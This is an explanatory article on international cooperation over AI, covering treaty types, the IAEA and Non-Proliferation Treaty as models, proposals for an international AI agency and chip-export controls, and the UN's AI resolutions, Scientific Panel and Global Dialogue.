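# International cooperation on AI: safety, development and humanitarian use

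## What international cooperation on AI can cover

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is joint work by governments, through treaties or looser arrangements, to prevent harm from AI systems and spread their benefits. Most of it is less than a decade old, but its legal vocabulary is much older. Article 1(3) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) lists among the organisation's purposes cooperation on problems "of an economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character" and on respect for human rights. Article 55 adds health and education to the matters that the United Nations is to promote. Officials who work on AI still use this text. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of an expert AI Advisory Body convened by the UN Secretary-General, treats the Charter as one of the foundations for any future AI institution.

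AI projects can fit each of the four categories. Several countries might pay for one computing centre that all their firms and universities can use (economic). Health ministries might exchange software that reads chest X-rays, for use where radiologists are scarce (social). Universities and broadcasters might collect speech and text in languages that AI systems handle badly (cultural). A weather service with a good flood-forecasting model might send its warnings to poorer countries downstream (humanitarian). Safety cooperation is different from these projects. For example, two governments might test the same AI system for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and compare their findings before the developer releases the system.

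Article 1(3) does not list safety as a category. Some AI dangers come under the Charter's first purpose, international peace and security. Others fit the article's four categories quite well, since an AI-run attack on banks is an economic problem and an engineered epidemic is a humanitarian one. It is therefore more useful to distinguish arrangements by their tasks. A *mandate* is the set of tasks that states have authorised an organisation or process to carry out, and *scope* is the range of subjects that an agreement or body deals with. A body whose scope includes all of AI may have a mandate only to write an annual report. Below, a *broad mandate* covers safety together with economic, social, cultural or humanitarian uses of AI, while a *safety-focused arrangement* is limited to preventing serious harm, for example by testing, warnings or limits on development.

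### Why governments cooperate

Countries have reason to cooperate on AI safety because the risks from a model can reach beyond the country that developed it. Only a handful of countries develop advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence at the time, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that borders do little to restrict access to many of the models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them, so a country with strict rules remains exposed to models released under lax rules elsewhere. A government that requires longer testing also delays only its own companies, even though other countries benefit from the added safety, and it may worry that a rival will use the time to get ahead. The UN's advisory panel feared a "race to the bottom"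 for this reason. An agreement can ease the worry if each government believes that the others will accept the same delay.

The benefits of AI are hard to share because the resources it needs are scarce. Training and running AI takes *compute* (the specialised chips and data centres that do the calculation), data, skilled people and the money to sustain them. The UN's AI Advisory Body found in 2024 that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models. It also pointed out that large parts of the world have too little data, a problem that tends to get less attention than the misuse of data. Systems trained without data from these places may be biased against the people who live there or of little use to them. The panel was less concerned about skills, because a country can buy or borrow AI without having many computer scientists,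 provided that enough people understand what the systems can and cannot do.

The resulting gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot is usually called the *AI divide*. There are two broad remedies. *Capacity-building* is help with the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. One example is a Chinese proposal of July 2026, reported by Fudan University, for 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. *Benefit sharing* means giving other countries access to AI itself, the resources behind it or the income from it. A hospital given free use of a diagnostic model shares in the benefits, but it may be no better able to check the model's errors or replace it if the supplier withdraws. The advisory panel acknowledged that both remedies have limits. It thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries the compute that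 even rich ones struggle to obtain, and instead proposed to "put a floor under the AI divide".

These two motives require different participants. A limit on dangerous development can work, at least for a time, with only the few states whose companies could break it. A programme to spread AI needs the many states that lack it and at least one participant with resources to share. The same few states belong in both groups, because they hold the compute and are the ones whose restraint matters. This makes issue linkage (joining separate subjects in one bargain so that each party gains overall) at least conceivable.

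So far, different institutions have tended to take up work on AI's dangers and work on spreading its benefits. Carnegie observed in 2024 that the dangers had drawn more attention in international governance than the benefits, and suggested that this might be because developing countries were poorly represented in the prominent initiatives. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions from 0 to 2 for how much weight they give to closing the AI divide. Of the eight they class as Western or like-minded, six scored 0 and two scored 1. Of the other seven, which include UN, African Union and Chinese initiatives, six scored 2.

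The scores are the researchers' own judgements of public documents, and they acknowledge that they have not yet formally tested whether other coders would agree. Their main index needs even more caution because it adds a founding text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. A body that pursued development and safety equally could therefore score near zero, as could one that pursued neither. The UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel, which the researchers coded together, scored exactly zero. The index shows which way a text leans, but not whether one organisation can pursue both development and safety.

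### What each type of instrument can make its members do

The title of an international document is a poor guide to its legal force. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written text, governed by international law, by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties for themselves. Any text that meets this definition is a treaty in the general sense, whether it is called a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement".

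**Declarations.** Governments often call an agreement a declaration because they want to state an aim without taking on a legal duty. Some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, but ordinary ones have at most what Justice Canada calls "political or moral force". A government that ignores one risks embarrassment. However, declarations are quick to agree, and the meetings that produce them can lead to practical work. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, 28 countries agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science.

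**Treaties** do bind, but often later and less tightly than the word suggests. The best AI example is a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention requires ratification, so signing it does not yet express consent to be bound. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* says a signatory to such a treaty must only refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat its purpose. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, and three of the five must be Council of Europe members, according to Data Phoenix's report on the treaty's opening. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including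 the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union, so the convention's main duties did not yet bind anyone.

Those duties also leave governments considerable discretion. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and may scale them to the severity and likelihood of the harm. The rules apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, a government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt. Because the convention was written to protect rights, it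 offers little protection against a dangerous model that is still inside a laboratory.

A treaty also raises the question of *verification*, or how to check that parties do what they agreed to do. Promises of help are fairly easy to check because the recipient knows whether it received what it was promised, such as a data centre. Promises of restraint are harder to check because a government needs some view into a rival's data centres, or a good substitute for one, to know that the rival is not training a forbidden system.

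Governments normally create **standing organisations** by treaty. These have an office, staff, a budget and a way of taking new decisions that last beyond the signing. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The founding text of such a body determines how much it can demand. Members commonly owe dues and must follow its procedures, but few such bodies can order a government to change its conduct. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that international institutions lack enforcement power, and that their members differ greatly in how seriously they take AI and how much they will spend on it.

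In **technical networks**, specialists in government agencies work with their counterparts abroad, sometimes under a memorandum of understanding, a less formal agreement that needs no ratification. The leading example is the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, whatever their official names. Such a network can't require much of its members, but it can produce a shared test that they use because it saves them from inventing their own. A regulator may later write that test into law.

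**Funds.** A fund usually has more influence over its recipients than over its donors. Donors tend to decide for themselves how much to give, whereas recipients must accept conditions on spending, reporting and audit to get a grant. The Green Climate Fund and the Global Environment Facility are well-known examples from climate policy. A fund can pay for computing time or training courses, but it has little leverage over rich countries that need no grant, which are where companies build the most advanced AI systems.

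### Comparing the arrangements

All these instruments operate at once. AI governance is what political scientists call a *regime complex*, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. The term goes back to Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). An inventory that Guey and colleagues cite lists more than a hundred AI governance bodies.

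Opinions differ on whether having many separate forums is a defect. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that attempts to consolidate them are premature and that the variety is a benefit. The Carnegie Endowment also favours a division of labour, since some tasks need every country and others only a few capable ones, but it warns of gaps, duplicated work and governments choosing whichever forum suits them. The UN's advisory panel was more concerned that many countries are left out, and counted 118 that belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

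Bodies as different as these can be compared by their scope and mandate, who may join, what members owe and who pays. Guey and colleagues distinguish bodies that admit any state from those that select members by region, capability or shared political values. This choice matters because a body that leaves out a major AI developer cannot limit what that developer does. What members owe depends partly on the type of instrument and partly on whether anyone can verify compliance. Compulsory dues, voluntary gifts and host-government funding give an organisation very different degrees of independence, and without any of these, it can do little to carry out a mandate to build capacity.

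The last question is what has resulted from the cooperation, which founding documents cannot show. Guey and colleagues give each body one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. For laws, they count the implementing apparatus in place of some of these. The Council of Europe's convention gets four points out of five, although it has yet to enter into force. Published reports and completed training courses are results of a kind, but they are weaker evidence of success than a developer fixing a dangerous fault because of a joint test, or a town evacuating in time because it received a flood warning.

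## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, is the best-known body that both promotes a technology and polices it. Its staff help countries use nuclear science in hospitals, farms and power stations, and its inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 the Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who suggested something similar for AI. The model appeals because countries accept checks in return for help with the technology. Researchers disagree about how well this exchange has worked for nuclear energy, and about whether AI has anything that inspectors could measure as they measure uranium.

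### Atoms for Peace and the Statute

The first American plan for controlling atomic energy, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. According to one explanation cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement US dominance.

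President Dwight Eisenhower asked for much less in the *“Atoms for Peace” Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953). He proposed that the leading nuclear governments, including the Soviet Union, donate uranium and fissionable material (which can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to a new agency. The agency would guard the stock and allocate it to farming, medicine and, above all, electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower hoped that the donations would also begin to shrink the stocks available for weapons. He saw a "great virtue" in being able to start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, which he thought would arouse suspicion on all sides.

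The IAEA's Statute, the founding treaty that governments concluded in October 1956, did provide for inspection. Under Article II, the Agency must seek to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Article III lists the Agency's functions, which include supplying materials, training scientists, setting safety standards and running *safeguards*, the checks against military use. Under the Statute these checks cover only what the Agency has supplied or what states ask it to cover, so a country could join the Agency and still build a bomb in a plant that inspectors had no right to enter.

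The Agency never became the fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. The Statute lets members donate whatever quantities of fuel "they deem advisable". By the time members adopted it, the United States had already negotiated its own atomic agreements with 39 countries. A government that wanted a reactor could usually get one directly from a supplier, so the Agency had little to offer in exchange for inspections.

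The IAEA Statute's drafters secured the participation of the countries that mattered most. The Statute could take effect only after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The Board of Governors runs the Agency between annual conferences. The Statute reserves some of the Board's seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the others by regional election.

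### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) greatly extended safeguards. Under it, countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to acquire one. Article III obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material in plants they built without help. It also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to any such country unless safeguards apply.

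In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Parties able to help must do so, with particular regard to developing countries. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The duties to accept inspection are much more exact than the promises of help. A state that joined late had to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joined and bring it into force within eighteen months, but nobody has to deliver a particular amount of help by a particular date. Article V also promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then imagined using to dig harbours and canals, but no market for them developed. An AI treaty could easily repeat this imbalance if it set precise limits on development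 but made only a general promise to share the benefits widely.

### Inspections and aid projects

In a safeguards inspection, the government declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors visit to compare the records with what they find. For projects that the Agency supports, Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people, although safeguards agreements under the NPT give narrower access. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must inform the UN Security Council. It can also suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials.

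A technical cooperation project starts with a request from a country. A health ministry may want to have its staff trained in radiotherapy, an agriculture ministry to sterilise insect pests with radiation, or a water authority to trace the source of its groundwater from isotopes. The Statute requires the Board to consider whether the project is useful and safe, whether the country could get the equipment elsewhere, and the special needs of poorer regions. The recipient must promise not to use the help for military purposes and must accept the relevant safeguards. Safeguards on a cancer ward are minimal because it has no bomb material to account for.

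Countries do not have to join the NPT to receive aid from the Agency. Article III of the Statute forbids the Agency from attaching conditions to aid if those conditions are incompatible with the Statute, and India, Israel and Pakistan are members of the Agency although they have never signed the NPT.

The two kinds of work are also funded differently. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of the operational regular budget of €436.1 million, and gives the same preliminary figure for 2027. Members fund this budget through compulsory dues. The technical cooperation programme is expected to receive €129.1 million in 2026 and €128.1 million in 2027, nearly all of it from voluntary contributions. Of the 2026 money, €35.2 million is for projects in human health, €17.6 million for food and agriculture and €3.2 million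 for water. The regular budget adds €31.1 million to manage the programme and €48.5 million for work on nuclear techniques in development. This brings total funding for aid to about €209 million, more than for verification, but it is less secure because much of it is voluntary.

Donors face some pressure to pay. Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, lists its $3.93 million payment for 2026 as a "voluntary assessed contribution". The payment is voluntary, but its expected size is known in advance.

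Members argue every year about the balance between promotion, safety and safeguards. The G77 (2026), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, wants the regular budget to reflect the "equal importance" of all three. The EU (2026) also supports technical cooperation, but stresses that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material grows. Neither side is getting much of what it wants. Members have held the regular budget at its 2025 cash level, with no allowance for inflation, and the EU warned that repeated budgets like this mean real cuts.

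### Whether help bought acceptance of inspection

Twenty countries have joined the Agency in the past decade, bringing its membership to 180. That shows the Agency offers something countries want, but it is weak evidence that they accept inspection in exchange for aid, because inspectors get access to all of a country's declared nuclear material through the NPT, not through Agency membership. Governments had other reasons to sign the NPT, such as fear of a neighbour's bomb or pressure from a superpower. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

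The technical cooperation programme's budget is also small. Divided equally among 180 members, it would give each about €700,000 a year, which would hardly sway a government that wanted a bomb. Permission to buy reactors and fuel is worth far more to a country that wants nuclear power. If any material benefit persuaded countries to accept inspection, it was probably the export rule in Article III of the NPT.

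Accepting safeguards did not guarantee that a state would comply with them. Iraq was an NPT party under safeguards when it ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors had mainly been checking the material that Iraq declared, so they uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2026 the Agency's Board was still pressing Iran over what its resolution called "long outstanding safeguards issues". Iran Daily, a Tehran newspaper, complains that the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology but that countries which pursue it meet with suspicion.

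India's 1974 test is the standard example of peaceful nuclear aid that went wrong. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but it accepted no IAEA inspections there. Its scientists extracted plutonium from the spent fuel and exploded a device underground in May 1974. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, which Article V of the NPT had offered as a benefit. The treaty forbids non-nuclear states to build explosive devices of any kind, but India had not signed it. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree conditions for future sales. The episode is strong evidence against aid without inspection, but weaker evidence about the IAEA's own exchange of aid for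 inspection, because the Agency had neither supplied the reactor nor gained the right to inspect it.

Pairing aid with inspection is harder to defend as a model, because studies have linked civilian nuclear aid to weapons programmes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that such aid makes countries more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they face military threats, because it trains specialists and lowers the cost of a later bomb. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for IAEA aid to projects related to producing and reprocessing nuclear fuel.

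Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. Such programmes add technical skill, but they also attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. The earlier findings also leave cause and effect unclear, since a government already thinking about a bomb has every reason to ask for civilian help. The dispute is not settled, but the risk clearly depends on the kind of aid. By the same reasoning, helping a country forecast floods with AI is much safer than helping it build a data centre large enough to train the most advanced models.

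### An International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes the most literal adaptation of the nuclear system, with one institution modelled on the IAEA and another on the NPT. His paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), appeared online in July 2025.

The International AI Agency would write common safety standards, monitor compliance and promote research and benefit sharing. It would grow out of the existing AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes. A member would receive help with skills and computing infrastructure, a part in joint projects for the public good, and some assurance that rivals were not neglecting safety. In return, it would regulate its largest domestic training runs. Belfield starts from the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that several governments had adopted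 or were considering. The member would then let the agency check compliance, at first by comparing published documents with independent tests, later by remote monitoring and perhaps eventually by visiting data centres. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a different system, modelled on civil aviation, in which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions instead of monitoring individual firms and facilities.

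The Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries to meet the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not, much as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Countries that complied could buy the chips but would have to keep track of them. Manufacturers and large buyers would first record each chip in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then make random checks. Later chips could carry hardware that answers a coded signal, and the delay in the answer would indicate roughly where the chip was. A more drastic option would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving approval.

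Unlike uranium, AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Belfield also argues that the scheme would be fairer to China than the US-led export controls in force when the paper was written, because it offers a way to regain access to chips.

The promotional half is much less developed. The paper mentions skills, infrastructure and public projects but proposes no budget for them, and permission to buy the best chips does little for a country that cannot afford them. Hatz describes a related plan, Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which makes broad sharing of benefits one of three founding commitments, along with domestic regulation and limits on exports to outsiders.

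China's membership is the greater difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies that excludes China is more likely than one that includes it, because of the general US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. The IAEA's founders, by contrast, included the Soviet Union. An alliance without China could still enforce standards on its own companies and customers, but it would have no inspectors in the country whose progress its members worry about most, and China would have good reason to see the agency as another Baruch Plan. The paper's proposal also relied on a US executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

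### Borrowing from health, trade and environmental bodies

A second proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, draws on several organisations. The World Internet Conference (2025), an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it, whose contributors include Chinese technology companies and foreign academics.

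The report recommends a platform under the UN General Assembly that would coordinate existing bodies, set standards and gradually gain some oversight powers. Its model for verification is the IAEA, and its models for much of the rest are the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Global Environment Facility.

| Model | What a state would receive | What it would accept |
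|---|---|---|
| WHO | Early warning of dangerous AI incidents; long-term help with skills and regulation | Risk assessments and reporting by its companies and laboratories; joint emergency measures, such as halting a deployment |
| WTO | A way to settle disputes with stronger states; easier access to technology; lighter duties for poorer members | Binding rulings; regular public reviews of its policies |
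| Global Environment Facility | Money for research, infrastructure and public data | No stated safety condition; a related scheme would tie debt relief to development targets |

The last row shows how far this differs from the nuclear bargain. Under the IAEA's Statute, a government that breaks its promises can lose its assistance. The World Internet Conference would instead publish assessments of each country's compliance, so that breaking a promise would damage a country's reputation. That should make the arrangement easier to join, especially for poorer countries, but it gives a powerful state little reason to stop a profitable project. The proposal also opposes export controls and "technological blockades", which it blames for shrinking the room for cooperation. Belfield's scheme depends on such controls, so the two proposals differ on the main means of enforcement.

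These models also have weaknesses. The WHO's health regulations are legally binding, but they impose no penalty on governments that report outbreaks late. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, and a losing party could then stall a ruling by appealing it. The Global Environment Facility has a good record of channelling money to developing countries, but it has no inspectors. The report acknowledges that AI governance cannot simply copy any of these institutions, but it does not explain how reporting duties, rulings and grants would work together if a major AI power refused to cooperate.

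### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The critics Hatz reviews object first that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear inspectors look for a few materials with limited uses, and the loss of a known quantity of plutonium is alarming in itself. A data centre can use the same chips to run a chatbot and to search for software vulnerabilities. Inspectors could count those chips and perhaps establish that someone had done a very large training run, but they would find it much harder to tell what the resulting model was for.

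Belfield's answer is to apply the rules only to the largest training runs and the most advanced chips, which make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Testers would also examine the finished models for dangerous abilities. This would spare most of the AI industry from inspection. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if training were spread over many sites, or if better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power.

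Software is also easy to copy. If a state misuses uranium that the IAEA supplied, the Board can ask for it back, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Belfield replies that training a model is still very physical, even though the model itself is not. The paper projects that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Only one to three companies control many of the steps in making those chips, whereas each type of equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

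That is a good argument for controlling training, but it offers no protection after a developer has released a model's parameters. Releasing the parameters also creates a problem for benefit sharing, because a country that can download a capable open-weight model has less need of the chips that are supposed to reward it for accepting inspection. Access through a supplier's servers would preserve the supplier's leverage, since the supplier could cut it off, but it would leave the recipient with the kind of dependence that many developing countries want to avoid.

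Governments built the first nuclear bombs and controlled the materials, whereas private companies now develop the most advanced AI and guard their methods from competitors and officials. Defenders of the comparison point out that there are only a few such companies, and that all of them need chips and data centres, which governments can regulate. The IAEA has always dealt with commercial secrets, and its Statute forbids staff to disclose them. But secrecy can still defeat an inspection regime. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors of data centres might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering, without seeing what they compute.

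Some critics add that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield thinks the major powers already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and expects joint testing to narrow the remaining differences. That expectation may be too hopeful, because tests can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how much delay or foreign inspection a government should accept to prevent one.

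Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history without expecting AI to resemble it. Hatz's reasons are that failures like the Baruch Plan are instructive, that past proposals make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, and that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This justifies studying the IAEA, but not copying it. For an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear record suggests that promising technical aid will not be a sufficient inducement by itself. The strongest inducement was access to goods that a few suppliers controlled, and the nearest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips.

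## The United Nations process on AI

The United Nations works on AI mainly through resolutions of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. These resolutions can create UN bodies and give UN staff new tasks, but they can only make recommendations to governments. The UN has no AI inspectors, and no scarce goods such as advanced chips to offer countries that accept inspection. The Assembly adopted its three main resolutions on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, each without a vote. All three treat AI first as a means of economic and social development. Safety appears throughout, mostly as a quality AI systems need to serve that purpose.

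### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting. "Sustainable development" refers to the 17 goals on poverty, health, education and other matters that UN members set for 2030. More than 120 states backed the text, according to IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The resolution calls on governments to narrow the gaps in AI between and within countries, and to develop rules for the technology. Its strongest passage, which IISD quotes, calls on them to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights, though each government decides for itself which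 systems these are.

China led the drafting of resolution 78/311, on "enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", which the Assembly adopted in July 2024. In it, the Assembly asks states to help developing countries through training, joint research, technical assistance and the sharing of technology on terms that both sides accept. The Assembly also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The resolution names no country, but the phrase fits China's complaints about American controls on chip exports.

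The two texts overlap a good deal. The American resolution also calls for closing the AI divide, and the Chinese one also refers to safe and trustworthy systems. The main difference is that Resolution 78/265 asks every government to regulate AI and respect human rights while using it, whereas 78/311 directs most of its requests to countries that have technology to share. Neither sets an amount of aid, a deadline or a test that a model must pass.

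Both resolutions apply only to non-military AI. This limit made consensus easier because no government had to discuss its weapons, and separate UN talks already covered autonomous weapons. But civilians and armies can often use the same model, so the boundary is less clear in practice.

Some critics thought the UN's initial view of AI was too optimistic. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2024) wrote that resolution 78/265 acknowledged some risks, "though not sufficiently". The article added that it was hard even to conceive of the risks that might come from systems able to act on their own and take control.

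### Seven proposals from the advisory body

The UN's AI Advisory Body published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives, and this has become the standard argument for a UN role. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had joined at least one, but 48 of the 54 in the African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group had joined none.

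The count shows that 118 governments were absent from the forums that had done most on safety, including the first two AI summits, but not that they had no say on AI anywhere. The advisory body left out regional work, such as the African Union's, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which almost every country had endorsed. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven initiatives it counted, but one of the seven was a G7 statement.

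The report made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity development network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also considered an international AI agency, but did not recommend creating one at that point.

The UN's AI Advisory Body wanted the capacity network to connect UN-affiliated centres that could offer expertise, computing power and training data. The network would match countries that need help with centres that can provide it, and encourage governments to open their own. The fund would collect money and gifts in kind from public and private donors, and use them to provide shared computing, data sets and testing tools to countries with no other way to get them.

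World leaders took up part of this list within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the wider Pact for the Future, and agreed in it to create the scientific panel and the dialogue. They asked the Secretary-General to present options for voluntary financing rather than agreeing to create the fund.

### How the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue work

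Diplomats negotiated the details from January 2025. A draft of 24 June was the first to state that the new bodies would deal only with non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

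The resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve three-year terms. They must disclose conflicts of interest and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated through an open call. After an independent review, the General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

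The Panel reviews existing research and does not test AI models itself. It must publish a summary report every year and can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its conclusions must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can report that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models but cannot tell governments to require outside testing. The Panel came close to a recommendation in its preliminary report of July 2026, which describes a UN-based platform for talks among developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

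The ban on military subjects has more effect on the report, which leaves out autonomous weapons altogether and considers the malicious use of chemistry and biology only where the military is not involved. The Panel's mandate covers a private group that uses AI to make a pathogen, but not a state weapons laboratory that does the same.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all governments and to accredited companies, universities and civil-society groups. The advisory body had suggested two meetings a year, one mainly about opportunities and the other mainly about risks, where governments could also share information about serious AI incidents. The Assembly chose a single annual meeting to cover all topics. The meeting's official purpose, quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons so that AI can contribute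 to the development goals and help close digital divides. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of the meeting's topics but is not part of its stated purpose.

### What governments did in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Other counts of participants range from 2,200 to 4,200. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

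The programme had four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The sessions on opportunities and AI divides ran in parallel for two hours on the first afternoon, and those on safety and human rights ran in parallel for three hours the next morning. Safety got an hour more than AI divides. A ministry that sent only one official had to choose between safety and human rights, and many small countries cannot afford to send more.

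In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. This suggests that the UN's emphasis on development reflects what most member governments want from the organisation.

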